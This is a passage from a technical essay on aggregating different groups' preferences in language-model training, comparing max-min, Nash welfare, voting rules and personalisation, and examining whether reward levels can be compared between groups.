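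The same mixture for rewards is $(1-\chi)\sum_u\eta_u R_u+\chi\min_u R_u$. In the running example, it selects A if $\chi$ is below 0.25 and C if it is above. At 0.25, the minority's total weight is $0.75\times 0.2+0.25=0.4$, the weight at which A and C tie. A developer could not reliably get something between A and C by adjusting $\chi$, although a KL penalty would make the change gradual.

Two features of Ramesh and colleagues' version limit the comparison with the max-min objective. First, a high DPO loss may not mean that the model serves a group badly. If a group's members choose inconsistently, no policy can predict their choices well, so the loss stays high and the group may keep its extra weight without benefiting from it. Second, they add the group's name or description to the prompt, so the model can answer different groups differently. They prove that, for given rewards and a policy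 flexible enough to do this fully, the policy that is best under the worst-group objective is also best under the ordinary one. When the prompt identifies the group, $\chi$ therefore matters only because real models have limited capacity and data.

### Adaptive weights in federated training

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compares the average, the minimum and an intermediate method as ways to combine rewards from different groups. It uses federated training, in which each group keeps its own preference data. A central server sends the model's answers to every group, receives a reward from each, and combines the rewards to update the model.

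Their method keeps a running score $h_g$ of how well the model has served each group. At every step the new score is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the group's latest average reward. The server then sets the groups' weights in proportion to

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{1-h_g}{0.1}\Big).$$

A group whose score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight, but every group gets some weight. The server combines the weighted rewards with the formula $\log\big(\frac1N\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\big)$, where $\alpha_g$ is the weight and $r_g$ the reward. This resembles Park and colleagues' soft minimum, but its exponents are positive and a soft minimum needs negative ones. Any priority for badly served groups therefore comes from the weights, not the exponential formula. Once the rewards are almost equal, the server switches to a plain average.

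The models predicted how groups answer survey questions. In one task a model gave a probability for each answer, and in the other it ranked the answers. The results below are for respondents grouped by country. Each cell shows the mean score across countries, then the lowest country's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task and model | Trained on the minimum | Trained on the average | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
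| Probabilities, Gemma-2-2B | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.861, 0.843 |
| Probabilities, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826, 0.801 | 0.826, 0.802 | 0.848, 0.834 |
| Probabilities, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.810, 0.786 | 0.726, 0.706 | 0.824, 0.809 |
| Ranking, Gemma-2-2B | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.511, 0.461 |
| Ranking, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.451, 0.431 | 0.526, 0.417 | 0.536, 0.487 |
| Ranking, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.422, 0.409 | 0.416, 0.353 | 0.442, 0.429 |

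APPA has the highest mean and the highest minimum in every row. Its largest gain over average training is on the ranking task with Gemma, where the lowest score rises by 28%, from 0.359 to 0.461. For American demographic groups, APPA does not always score highest. Training on the minimum gives a higher mean on the probability task with Qwen (0.823 against 0.780). It also gives slightly higher minimums on the ranking task with both Llama (0.294 against 0.285) and Qwen (0.237 against 0.230).

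Training on the minimum usually produced a lower minimum than APPA did. A policy that truly maximised the lowest score could not score below another policy on that measure, so the problem must lie in the training rather than the goal. Srewa and colleagues warn that following only the worst-off group discards the other groups' feedback and can stall learning once that group improves. Their server also combines the rewards separately for each prompt, so its minimum seems closer to the stricter per-prompt objective than to the MaxMin-RLHF objective, which averages over prompts before taking the minimum. The experiment is therefore evidence that spreading the weight can improve training, but weak evidence about whether max-min is the right aim.

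The scores also depend on a model called PluralLLM, which predicts each group's survey answers and provides both the training rewards and the test targets. All three language models are small, and predicting survey answers is much simpler than writing replies that people with different tastes would like.

### Nash welfare for equally accurate answers

*TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies Nash welfare to personalised models, which may give some people less accurate answers even to questions with one correct answer. In an earlier study it cites, the same model was right 54% of the time when it took on the persona of a Trump supporter and 62% with that of an Obama supporter. The method aims to make accuracy the same for every group while still adapting the style to the user.

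They define 75 groups by characteristics such as age, gender and education. For each training question, eight copies of a model answer on behalf of people from different groups. The copies have up to four turns to revise their answers after feedback that compares them. An answer earns reward for being correct and for suiting the person's preferred style, and loses reward if its correctness differs from the average across the groups. With $R_i$ for the total reward of copy $i$ and $m$ copies, the objective is

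$$\frac1m\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i=1}^m \big(R_i+\lambda\log(R_i+\epsilon)\big)\Big],$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm defined. The sum of logarithms is the logarithm of Nash welfare, so $\lambda=0$ gives the average and a very large $\lambda$ gives almost pure Nash welfare. With $\lambda=1$ and a negligible $\epsilon$, a small gain counts 6 times its size at a reward of 0.2 and 2.25 times at 0.8. No value of $\lambda$ gives max-min.

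Nguyen and colleagues trained a Qwen model with four billion parameters, then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the Nash term, the worst group's accuracy on StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes, fell from 77.3% to 61.3%, and mean accuracy fell from 78.8% to 70.8%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the worst group fell from 80.0% to 71.3% and the mean from 80.5% to 78.6%. The Nash term helped the worst group most, and it also raised the average.

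This is a favourable case for giving the worst-off extra weight, because the model can answer each group separately and a correct answer for one group does not require a wrong one for another. The MMLU-Pro comparison also uses prompts that do not state the preferred style. When the prompt did state it, the full method's worst group was 7.4 points below the mean, only slightly better than the untrained model's 8.1. Nguyen and colleagues do not report a version with max-min in place of Nash welfare, so the results support adding the Nash term but not choosing it over max-min.

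The Nash term may also not work as described. In practice, the model learns to imitate recorded answers, and the term multiplies each answer's training weight by a power of its expected future reward. This strongly suppresses very bad answers, but it gives more weight to answers with higher rewards, so it does not directly shift training towards a group that is doing badly.

### The number that someone must choose

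Defenders of max-min can reply that every compromise needs numbers that someone must choose and defend. The power mean needs $\alpha$, the Gini function needs a list of weights, the soft minimum needs $\kappa$, and the mixed objectives need $\chi$ or $\lambda$. The choice has large effects. In the running example, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 2 increases the minority's reward from 0.13 to 0.43. A developer could also train the model it already prefers, then look for a value that justifies it.

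In published methods, the choice of how much extra weight to give the worst-off group can easily look like a technical detail. Srewa and colleagues set a constant in their weighting formula to 0.1 for all experiments and leave a fuller search to future work. With a constant of 0.05, a group whose score is 0.1 behind would get 7.4 times the other group's weight, and with 0.5 it would get only 1.2 times.

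A prioritarian can answer that the average and max-min also take a position on the same scale, at $\alpha=0$ and at its upper limit. Choosing an endpoint avoids explaining a number, but still requires a judgement about how much the worst-off should count. The economist Arthur Okun suggested a way to make that judgement concrete in 1975. Imagine carrying money from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket, and ask how much may leak out before the transfer stops being worthwhile. Under the power mean, a small transfer of reward between two equally large groups is worthwhile if the fraction that arrives is more than

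$$\Big(\frac{R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}}}\Big)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose one group has twice the reward of the other, and some reward is transferred from the better-off group to the worse-off one. For the transfer to be justified, all of it must arrive under the average, half under Nash welfare, and a quarter under $\alpha=2$. Under max-min, the transfer is justified however little arrives. People can give reasons for how much should have to arrive more easily than for a value of $\alpha$. They would still disagree, and the developer would need some rule to combine their answers.

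A stronger argument for max-min concerns measurement. Like leximin, max-min can compare two sets of group rewards without knowing the sizes of gains and losses. An intermediate rule needs those sizes, and Nash welfare also needs a meaningful zero. This advantage is smaller in training, because $R_u$ is an average over prompts and responses, which already requires the sizes of rewards within each group to be meaningful. Still, a developer who can rank the groups' satisfaction but cannot compare the sizes of their gains and losses has no sound basis for choosing $\alpha$.

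## The case for voting rules or separate models instead

The average objective, the max-min objective and the compromises between them all train one policy and score it by adding or comparing the groups' rewards. Voting rules also produce a single policy, but they use only which answers people prefer, so it doesn't matter whether a reward of 0.6 means the same to two groups. Separate models can give different people different answers, which can remove the conflict between those people.

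### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response. A reward model that scores X above Y and Y above Z must also score X above Z. But majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X even when every individual is consistent, and a preference model can represent that cycle.

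Because responses no longer have scores, training needs a new goal. Munos and colleagues set up a game in which two policies answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the chance that a random person prefers its answer. They look for

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

This policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by switching. No rival policy beats it more than half the time. The formula looks like the max-min objective, but its minimum is over rival policies rather than groups of people, so a policy can meet this standard while one group dislikes all its answers.

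During training, the current policy generates one response, and a blend of the current and reference policies generates another. The reward is the preference model's estimate of how likely people are to prefer the first response. On a summarisation task, a language model judge chose the best version's summaries over those from ordinary RLHF about 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues say the experiment does not establish which method is better, because the two use different learned models.

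A developer can also compute the equilibrium without training. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, draw responses from an existing model, use a preference model to compare every pair, and solve a small linear program for the probability of giving each response. On a summarisation dataset, this method matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the experimental result. It depends on the preference model's error multiplied by a coverage term, which is at least as large as the number of possible responses. With 1,000 responses, the typical error would have to be below about 0.0003 for the guarantee to rule anything out.

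### Maximal lotteries

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that Nash learning approximates a voting rule from the 1960s. The rule selects a maximal lottery, which gives each option a probability such that no other set of probabilities would, on average, beat it in a majority vote.

1. For each pair of responses, subtract the number of people who prefer the second from the number who prefer the first. Call the result $M_{ab}$.
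2. Treat these margins as the payoffs of a game between two lotteries over responses.
3. Choose a lottery $\pi$ that never loses on average, so that $\pi^{\top}M\pi'\ge 0$ for every rival lottery $\pi'$.

In the running example, the 80% majority ranks the responses A, C, B and the 20% minority ranks them B, C, A. If everyone votes by these rankings, the margins per hundred people are as follows.

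| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +60 | +60 |
| B | −60 | 0 | −60 |
| C | −60 | +60 | 0 |

A lottery that gives A with probability $p$ loses to A by an average of $60(1-p)$ votes. Only $p=1$ avoids a loss, so the policy always gives A and the minority's reward is 0.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this kind of result as an advantage. A is a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. They argue that a model should give such a response whenever one exists. A would still win with a majority of 51%, while the average objective switches to C once the majority falls below 60%, so in this example voting protects the minority less than averaging does.

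The result changes when people choose inconsistently. If they follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a member of the majority chooses A over C only 60% of the time, while a member of the minority chooses C over A 65% of the time. With a 55 to 45 split between the groups, people choose C over A 51% of the time, and Nash learning selects C.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared the two approaches on a question about favourite colours. Two of five simulated people ranked red first, then green, then blue, and the other three ranked blue first, then red, then green. The researchers trained copies of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 2,048 comparisons drawn from this population. Ordinary RLHF produced a model that nearly always answered red, as expected from its Borda behaviour, while training for a maximal lottery produced one that nearly always answered blue. When the researchers removed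 green, ordinary RLHF switched to blue.

They count the switch against RLHF because green is nobody's favourite and should not affect the choice between red and blue. But two in five people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last, so someone concerned about the worst-served people has a reason to prefer red. Ordinary training selected red here without aiming to protect anybody.

Maximal lotteries have another advantage for language models, which can word the same answer in thousands of ways. Adding near-copies of a response does not change the total probability of the other responses. Under the Borda rule, near-copies of a weak response can change which stronger response wins.

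### When voting preserves minority views

A maximal lottery gives a mixture of answers when majorities form a cycle. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one type of person always prefers Q to P, another always prefers P to R, and a third always prefers R to Q. Each type has no preference within the other two pairs. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, Nash learning gives P and Q 35% of the time each and R 30% of the time. A reward model scores P slightly higher than the others, so ordinary training with a negligible KL penalty gives P every time.

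*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without ties, Nash learning mixes responses if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. With two groups of unequal size whose members vote consistently, the larger group's favourite is always a Condorcet winner. Nash learning then always produces that favourite, and the minority's preferences have no effect, even if the groups are nearly equal in size.

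Liu and colleagues are more optimistic about varied populations. They assume that each annotator ranks the responses independently, and they limit how much more popular one response can be than another. Under these assumptions, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists approaches zero as the number of responses $n$ grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it falls as $1/\sqrt n$ with three annotators and close to $1/n$ with many. The independence assumption fits matters of taste better than political disputes, because it leaves out large blocs of people who rank responses alike.

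Even a mixture may leave a minority out. Suppose three equal blocs make up 90% of the population. Their rankings of X, Y and Z form a cycle, but they all rank W last, while the remaining 10% rank W first. W loses to each of the other options by 90% to 10%, so the maximal lottery never includes it. A defender of voting could instead draw a person at random and give that person's favourite response. In the running example, this would give A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, for average rewards of 0.8 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority. This method guarantees each group a share of the responses in proportion to its size, but it never selects C, which would give the minority 0.6.

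### Letting the model see the group

If the policy knows which group a user belongs to, it can give A to the majority and B to the minority. Both groups then get a reward of 1, and nobody has to decide how to weigh one against the other.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that writing the group into the prompt makes the objectives agree. With the KL penalty included, a group's regret is zero only if the policy answers that group exactly as the group's best policy would. An unrestricted policy can do this for every group at once, since changing its answers to one group does not affect its answers to another. Each group then has the highest value it could have under any policy, so both the average and the minimum are as high as possible.

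Ramesh and colleagues apply this result to training in their Proposition 2. A developer could protect the worst group when fitting the rewards or when optimising the policy, and they show that both approaches give the same DPO loss. In the proof, they call the policy that is best for every group the optimal policy for the worst-group objective, but other policies can tie with it. For example, if one group can reach at most 0.7 and another can reach 1, a policy that gives them 0.7 and 0.8 also has the highest possible minimum.

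Models have limited capacity and data, so improving answers for one group can make them worse for another. Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The model was already less accurate for two of the countries before preference training, and giving those two more weight in training raised accuracy for the worst-served group. Ramesh and colleagues say the method has no significant advantage when groups have equal amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

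The conflict between groups also returns when the model can't reliably tell which group a user belongs to. Suppose it correctly identifies 95% of the majority but only 50% of the minority, and treats everyone else as a member of the wrong group. The average objective gives each user their apparent group's favourite, so the majority's reward is 0.95 and the minority's is 0.50. The max-min objective gives C about two-thirds of the time to users who appear to be in the majority, because some of them belong to the minority. Both groups then have a reward of about 0.70.

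### How well personalisation works

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) offers evidence that people want different things from a model. It ranks language models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings, two ways of scoring models from votes. The gap between these figures suggests that rankings based on one person's votes are noisy, so the lower figure probably overstates how much people disagree.

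Predicting what a particular person wants is still difficult. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions, each with two answers written by a language model. One answer meets the user's personal criteria and the other avoids them. Human raters gave the first kind an average of about 4.9 out of 5 on those criteria and the second about 1.5, while both averaged above 4.2 on general quality. The most accurate reward model, Gemini-3-Flash, chose the answer that met the user's criteria at most 76% of the time.

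That figure is weak evidence of how well a reward model can use knowledge of a person, because the main test withholds the user's history. A model can beat chance just because the answers that met the criteria were also somewhat better in general. Reward models fine-tuned for personalisation scored between 49% and 68%. Some of these methods are designed to learn from several questions per user, but the dataset has only one per user.

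*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) finds a similar problem with judging personalised answers. Reward models trained on human ratings correlated with those ratings at only about 0.3, and strong general-purpose language models did no better. The annotators also agreed only moderately with one another, which limits how well any single judge can do. The paper concludes that the user should ideally be the judge.

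Another approach is to let users state their preferences. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, let each user set weights on several objectives. A separate reward model for each objective shifts the next-word probabilities without changing the underlying model. They report better trade-offs than earlier methods of this kind. The developer does not have to guess which group a user belongs to or train a model for each group, but the user has to know what to ask for, and someone still has to choose the objectives and the default weights.

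### Where people must share an answer

Some uses of a language model require the same answer for everyone. All readers of a public notice or an encyclopaedia article see the same text, and everyone in a group chat sees the same reply. A new or anonymous user gives the model little to adapt to, so the default policy has to suit a wide range of people. Rules about what a model should refuse to help with also have to apply to all users if their purpose is to protect other people. For example, someone who wants help harassing a neighbour may prefer a personalised model that provides it, but this would harm the neighbour. In all these cases, the developer still has to choose whether to train for the average, the minimum or a compromise, or to use a vote.

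Critics also object to personalisation even where it is possible. They worry about privacy, because a model may need to know a user's religion, income or politics to serve them well. Letting users state how they want the model to answer reduces the need for such information, but people who say nothing get the default. Group labels can also lead to stereotyping, since a model that knows only someone's age and country will give them what people of that age and country usually like. Learning from each person's choices avoids this, but it takes more data, and current reward models are not good at it.

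The most serious objection is that a model that adapts its political answers to each side may please everyone while leaving them with incompatible beliefs about the facts. Nguyen and colleagues respond by adapting the style and rewarding accuracy equally for every group. This works for questions with one correct answer, but the line between style and substance is often unclear. In the college-admissions example, the seemingly harmless choice to leave out the Pell Grant for students who appear wealthy hurts any of them who actually need the money. A developer can prevent that by requiring the model to mention the grant to everybody, but the wealthier students then get an answer they like slightly less.

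## Can rewards be compared between groups?

When one answer has to serve everybody, a developer who wants to protect the worst-off group must first identify it. Max-min training does this by comparing the outputs of reward models fitted separately to each group's choices, but those choices don't put the groups' rewards on a common scale. A reward of 0.6 may mean contentment in one group and mild annoyance in another. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparability.

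### What each rule has to compare

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. Sen treated comparability as a matter of degree. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, he asked which changes to the numbers representing people's satisfaction do not alter a rule's ranking, since the rule needs only the information those changes preserve.

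Suppose each group's reward $R_u$ becomes $a_u+bR_u$, where $b$ is positive and the same for everyone but $a_u$ may differ between groups. The population average becomes

$$\sum_u \eta_u\,(a_u+bR_u)=\sum_u\eta_u a_u+b\sum_u\eta_u R_u .$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The average needs comparable units, so that a gain of 0.1 means the same in both groups, but it doesn't need comparable levels.

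Taking the minimum requires reward levels that are comparable between groups, because it depends on which group's reward is lowest. The resulting ranking, like leximin's, stays the same if the same increasing function is applied to every group's reward, but it may change if the constants $a_u$ differ between groups.

Max-min training needs all the information that average training needs, and it also needs reward levels to be comparable between groups. It averages rewards over responses, so it relies on the sizes of rewards within each group. If reward levels are also comparable between groups, then so are units of reward. Economists often conclude that the minimum needs less information than the average, which is true of finished outcomes but not when rewards are first averaged over responses.

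Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, worked in the other direction, from the information to the rule. They assumed the Pareto condition, anonymity, and that the ranking of two options depends only on how well off each person is under those two. If units are comparable and levels are not, only the sum of utilities satisfies these conditions. If levels are comparable and units are not, and people who are indifferent have no influence, two rules remain: leximin and its mirror image, which gives absolute priority to the best-off. A mild equity condition rules out the mirror image. If neither is comparable, Arrow's impossibility theorem applies, and Sen showed that knowing the size of each person's own gains does not help. (Voting rules do without the comparison by using only who prefers what.)

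### What pairwise choices leave open

Bradley-Terry choices depend only on differences in reward, so adding any amount $c_u(x)$ to group $u$'s rewards for all the answers to a prompt leaves the predicted choices and the training loss as they were. The amount can even vary from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. For a whole policy, the effect is

$$R_u(\pi)\;\longrightarrow\;R_u(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[c_u(x)\big].$$

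Adding a constant to the scores from a single reward model is harmless, since every policy's score moves by the same amount. When there are several reward models, each has its own constant, which depends on arbitrary factors such as the network's starting weights.

In the running example, A gives a reward of 1 to the majority and 0 to the minority, B gives 0 and 1, and C gives 0.6 to each. Without a KL penalty, max-min selects C. Subtracting 0.5 from every minority reward leaves the minority with −0.5 from A, 0.5 from B and 0.1 from C. Its members would still make exactly the same choices, and the average objective still selects A, but max-min moves towards B because the minority now gets less than the majority from C. If B's share is $b$, the majority gets $0.6-0.6b$ and the minority gets $0.1+0.4b$ on the new scale. These are equal at $b=0.5$, so the policy becomes an equal mix of B and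 C, which gives the majority 0.3 and the minority 0.8 on the original scale.

The shift creates a gap of the same size between the groups' actual rewards. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) shows why, using a max-min method that steers a model while it writes. The method takes the minimum over objectives such as safety and helpfulness rather than over groups of people, but the mathematics is the same. At the solution, all objectives with positive weight have equal expected values, and the others have higher ones. In the example, max-min equalises the *recorded* rewards, so subtracting 0.5 from the minority's recorded reward makes its actual reward 0.5 higher than the majority's.

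A larger shift has a larger effect. Subtracting 1 or more makes the policy always give B, and adding 1 or more makes it always give A. A developer could make max-min select any policy between the minority's favourite and the majority's by varying a constant that the data cannot determine.

The scale matters too, because max-min can give less to a group whose rewards are recorded on a larger scale. Doubling the minority's original rewards makes A, B and C worth 0, 2 and 1.2 to it. C now appears to serve the minority better than the majority, so max-min mixes in A. If C's share is $c$, the majority gets $1-0.4c$ and the minority gets $1.2c$, which are equal at $c=0.625$. The policy therefore gives A 37.5% of the time and C 62.5%. The minority's recorded reward is 0.75, but on the original scale it gets 0.375, down from 0.6.

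Doubling a group's rewards has the same effect on the average objective as doubling the group's weight. If the minority's rewards are doubled here, A still has the highest average, with 0.80 against 0.72 for C. Tripling them raises C's average to 0.84, and C is selected instead. Scaling up a group's rewards helps that group under the average but, in this example, hurts it under max-min.

The Bradley-Terry formula leaves the constant free but sets the scale by how consistently people choose, so a reward gap of 1 always means a 73% chance of preferring the higher-reward answer. However, consistency is a poor measure of how much people care. If two groups have equally strong preferences and one answers more carefully, the careful group's reward gaps come out larger.

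Disagreement inside a group has a similar effect. Chakraborty and colleagues define a group's preference probability as the share of its members who prefer the first answer, so the fitted reward gap between two answers measures agreement within the group. The gap is $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.2, if 90% of members prefer the first answer and 0.4 if 60% do, however strongly they feel.

### Measuring from the reference policy

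A developer can remove the unknown constant by measuring each group's gain over the reference policy (the model before preference training), $R_u(\pi)-R_u(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, because the constant appears in both terms and cancels. Bargaining theorists call maximizing the smallest gain the egalitarian solution. Here, the reference policy is the outcome if the parties fail to agree.

A drawback of comparing gains is that the reference policy becomes the standard of fairness. Suppose it gives A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%, so the majority starts at 0.74 and the minority at 0.34. Maximising the smaller gain leads to a mix of 40% A and 60% C. Each group gains 0.02, finishing at 0.76 and 0.36, so the majority keeps its lead of 0.4. Anyone who thinks the reference policy was biased has no reason to want equal gains over it.

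This repair also leaves the units alone. A group whose choices are more consistent still records larger gains from the same improvement.

### Rescaling to a common range

Rescaling each group's rewards so that its worst answer gets 0 and its best gets 1 removes both problems, because any added constant or multiplier cancels out. But it also assumes that every group has the same amount at stake. In the Pell Grant example, the wealthier students' reward gap of 1 and the poorer students' gap of 5 both become 1. A model trained with max-min then mentions the grant half the time, although the poorer students care far more about whether it does.

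Rescaling rewards to a common range can also make the result depend on answers that the model would never give. Add to the running example an answer D, an insult worth −1 to the minority and 0 to the majority. The minority's range now runs from −1 to 1, so A, B and C rescale to 0.5, 1 and 0.8. Max-min now mixes A with C, and the minority's reward on the original scale falls from 0.6 to 0.43. This happens because adding D raises the minority's rescaled reward for A from 0 to 0.5, even though A neglects them as much as before.

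Dividing by the standard deviation of rewards under the reference policy reduces this problem, because an answer that the policy almost never gives hardly affects the standard deviation. The scale then depends on how varied the reference policy's answers are.

### Minimising the largest regret

Regret compares each group with what it could have had:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_u\;\big[R_u(\pi_u^*)-R_u(\pi)\big],$$

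where $\pi_u^*$ is the best policy for group $u$ alone. Again the constant cancels. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) propose this aim for preference training in *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They infer types of annotator from the choices, train a policy for each type, and combine the policies so that the largest regret is as small as possible.

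Regret suits DPO particularly well. DPO learns a policy for each group and recovers the reward from it as

$$r_u(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_u^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z_u(x).$$

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so pairwise choices carry no information about it. A developer would have to make up its value to maximise the lowest reward, but doesn't need it to minimise regret.

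Agarwal and Zhang (2022) make a more general case for the criterion in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. Some data are harder to predict than others, and protecting the group with the highest loss can waste effort on errors that no model could avoid. Suppose the lowest possible error rates for two groups are 30% and 5%. One model has error rates of 30% and 20%, and another has 32% and 6%. The first has the lower worst error, but the second's error is only 2 points higher for one group and is 14 points lower for the other. Measured from the lowest possible rates, the largest regret is 15 points for the first model and 2 for the second.

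The same reasoning is less attractive when the group with poor prospects is one that the model serves badly. If the best available policy for speakers of a small language gives them a reward of 0.3, and they get 0.3, their regret is zero. A majority that gets 0.8 but could have had 1 has a regret of 0.2, so it counts as worse treated. Comparing groups by regret evens out how much each gives up, but it gives no priority to people for being badly off, which was the concern that led defenders of max-min to Rawls.

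Regret also depends on the scale of the rewards, but in the opposite direction from the lowest reward. Doubling the minority's rewards in the running example doubles its regret, which moves the policy towards B. On the original scale, the minority then gets 0.71 and the majority 0.43. The table shows the outcomes for all these measures on the original scale, with the majority first. The row for gains uses the reference policy described above.

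| What the objective uses | Original rewards | Minority's rewards less 0.5 | Minority's rewards doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Lowest reward | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.8) | (0.75, 0.375) |
| Lowest gain over reference policy | (0.76, 0.36) | (0.76, 0.36) | (0.77, 0.35) |
| Largest regret | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.43, 0.71) |
| Lowest reward on a common range | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) |

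The Pell Grant example shows how much depends on the choice. The gaps are still 1 and 5, and the chatbot mentions the grant in a share $m$ of its answers. If each group's zero is its worst answer, the wealthier students get $1-m$ and the poorer students get $5m$, so under max-min the chatbot mentions the grant one time in six. If the developer minimises regret instead, the losses are $m$ and $5(1-m)$, and the chatbot mentions it five times in six. If both groups' rewards are scaled to a common range, the chatbot mentions it half the time. All three policies protect the "worst-off" group and fit the same choices perfectly.

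### What published methods do

Chakraborty and colleagues do not report putting the reward models in MaxMin-RLHF on a common scale. Their theorem about pooled training concerns the alignment gap, which is a regret, so adding a constant to a group's rewards does not change it. But their training objective uses reward levels, which such a constant does change. Their evaluation avoids this problem because each group's win rate compares the new model with the original one by that group's own standard. However, good win rates do not show that the algorithm was helping the least-satisfied group at each step.

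Mukherjee and colleagues make rewards slightly easier to compare between groups by defining each group's reward as a weighted average of scores for shared traits, with weights that sum to one. Adding 1 to every trait's score raises every group's reward by 1. But a constant can also be added to a single trait's scores without changing any pairwise choice. If the majority puts 90% of its weight on the first trait and the minority puts 20%, adding 1 to that trait's scores raises the majority's reward by 0.9 and the minority's by 0.2.

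An experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues shows how easily the ranking of groups can change. The simulated majority wants dialogue that is 30% helpful and 70% harmless, the minority wants only helpfulness, and two existing reward models supply the scores. When the minority is 1% of the population, the policy from MaxMin-RLHF scores an average of −0.119 for the majority and −0.038 for the minority. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the smaller group does not have the lower reward. Adding just 0.12 to the harmlessness model's scores would raise the majority to −0.035 and reverse the order. In their other tasks, they normalise some ingredients of the simulated preferences, such as answer length, but they do not report normalising the learned group rewards.

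They also state a lemma that seems to make the comparison unnecessary, but it cannot hold for arbitrary rewards. According to the lemma, the worst-off group is the one whose own best policy, under the KL penalty, has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability most widely. But subtracting 10 from all of a group's rewards can make that group the worst off under every policy without changing its best policy or that policy's entropy. If the reference policy is uniform, the group with the highest entropy is the one that cares least which answer it gets. The estimate of how many comparisons max-min training requires relies on this lemma, so it has the same problem.

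Son and colleagues report normalising the scores for one of their datasets. They score answers for safety, truthfulness and three other qualities, then standardise each score by its mean and standard deviation over the reference model's answers. Each score is then measured from the reference model's average, and all five share a common unit. They report no such step for a second dataset, where the objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness and the scores come from two separate reward models.

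An example from that second dataset shows why the step matters. A user asks the chatbot what it thinks is the ugliest part of its body. The answer chosen with equal weights scores 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness, and the answer chosen by the max-min method scores 1.41 and 1.15. The max-min answer has the higher minimum, 1.15 against −0.35. Adding 2 to every helpfulness score changes no predicted preference, but it reverses this order, because the minimum becomes 1.65 for the equal-weights answer and 1.41 for the max-min answer.

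GPT-4o also graded both qualities on nearly identical ten-point scales, which gives a rough common standard. An answer won if the lower of its two grades beat the lower of the original model's two grades. The max-min method won 59.1% of the time and equal weighting won 57.6%. With 1,024 prompts, this 1.5-point difference is within sampling error, so the test gives little evidence that the max-min method is better than equal weighting.

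Some training algorithms normalise rewards automatically, but only after comparing them. In a max-min baseline that Son and colleagues built, the algorithm finds the objective with the lowest average raw score for each prompt, then subtracts that average. The subtraction steadies the training but doesn't change which objective was chosen.

Other recent methods avoid learned reward levels by using the same measure for everyone. Srewa and colleagues score each group between 0 and 1 by how well the model predicts that group's survey answers, and Nguyen and colleagues compare groups by accuracy. These scores are comparable as measures of prediction or accuracy, but they measure satisfaction less well, since a wrong answer may matter much more to one group than to another.

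### Working with a rough comparison

A developer could obtain levels by asking people to rate their satisfaction on a scale with described points, such as "this answer was useless to me". People still use such scales differently, and people in some cultures avoid extreme marks. The max-min objective also gives groups an incentive to understate their satisfaction. In the running example, a minority that lowered all its ratings by 0.5 would raise its true reward from 0.6 to 0.8. Outcomes that don't depend on anyone's report, such as whether students applied for aid they were entitled to, are harder to manipulate and closer to Rawls's primary goods than expressed satisfaction is, but they exist only for some uses of a model.

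Inexact comparisons can still be useful. Sen proposed partial comparability, in which the analyst considers a range of plausible scales and accepts the conclusions that hold for all of them. In the example, the average objective selects A unless a unit of the minority's reward should count at least 2.67 times as much as a unit of the majority's. A developer who is confident that the true ratio is between 0.5 and 2 can rely on that result without knowing the exact ratio.

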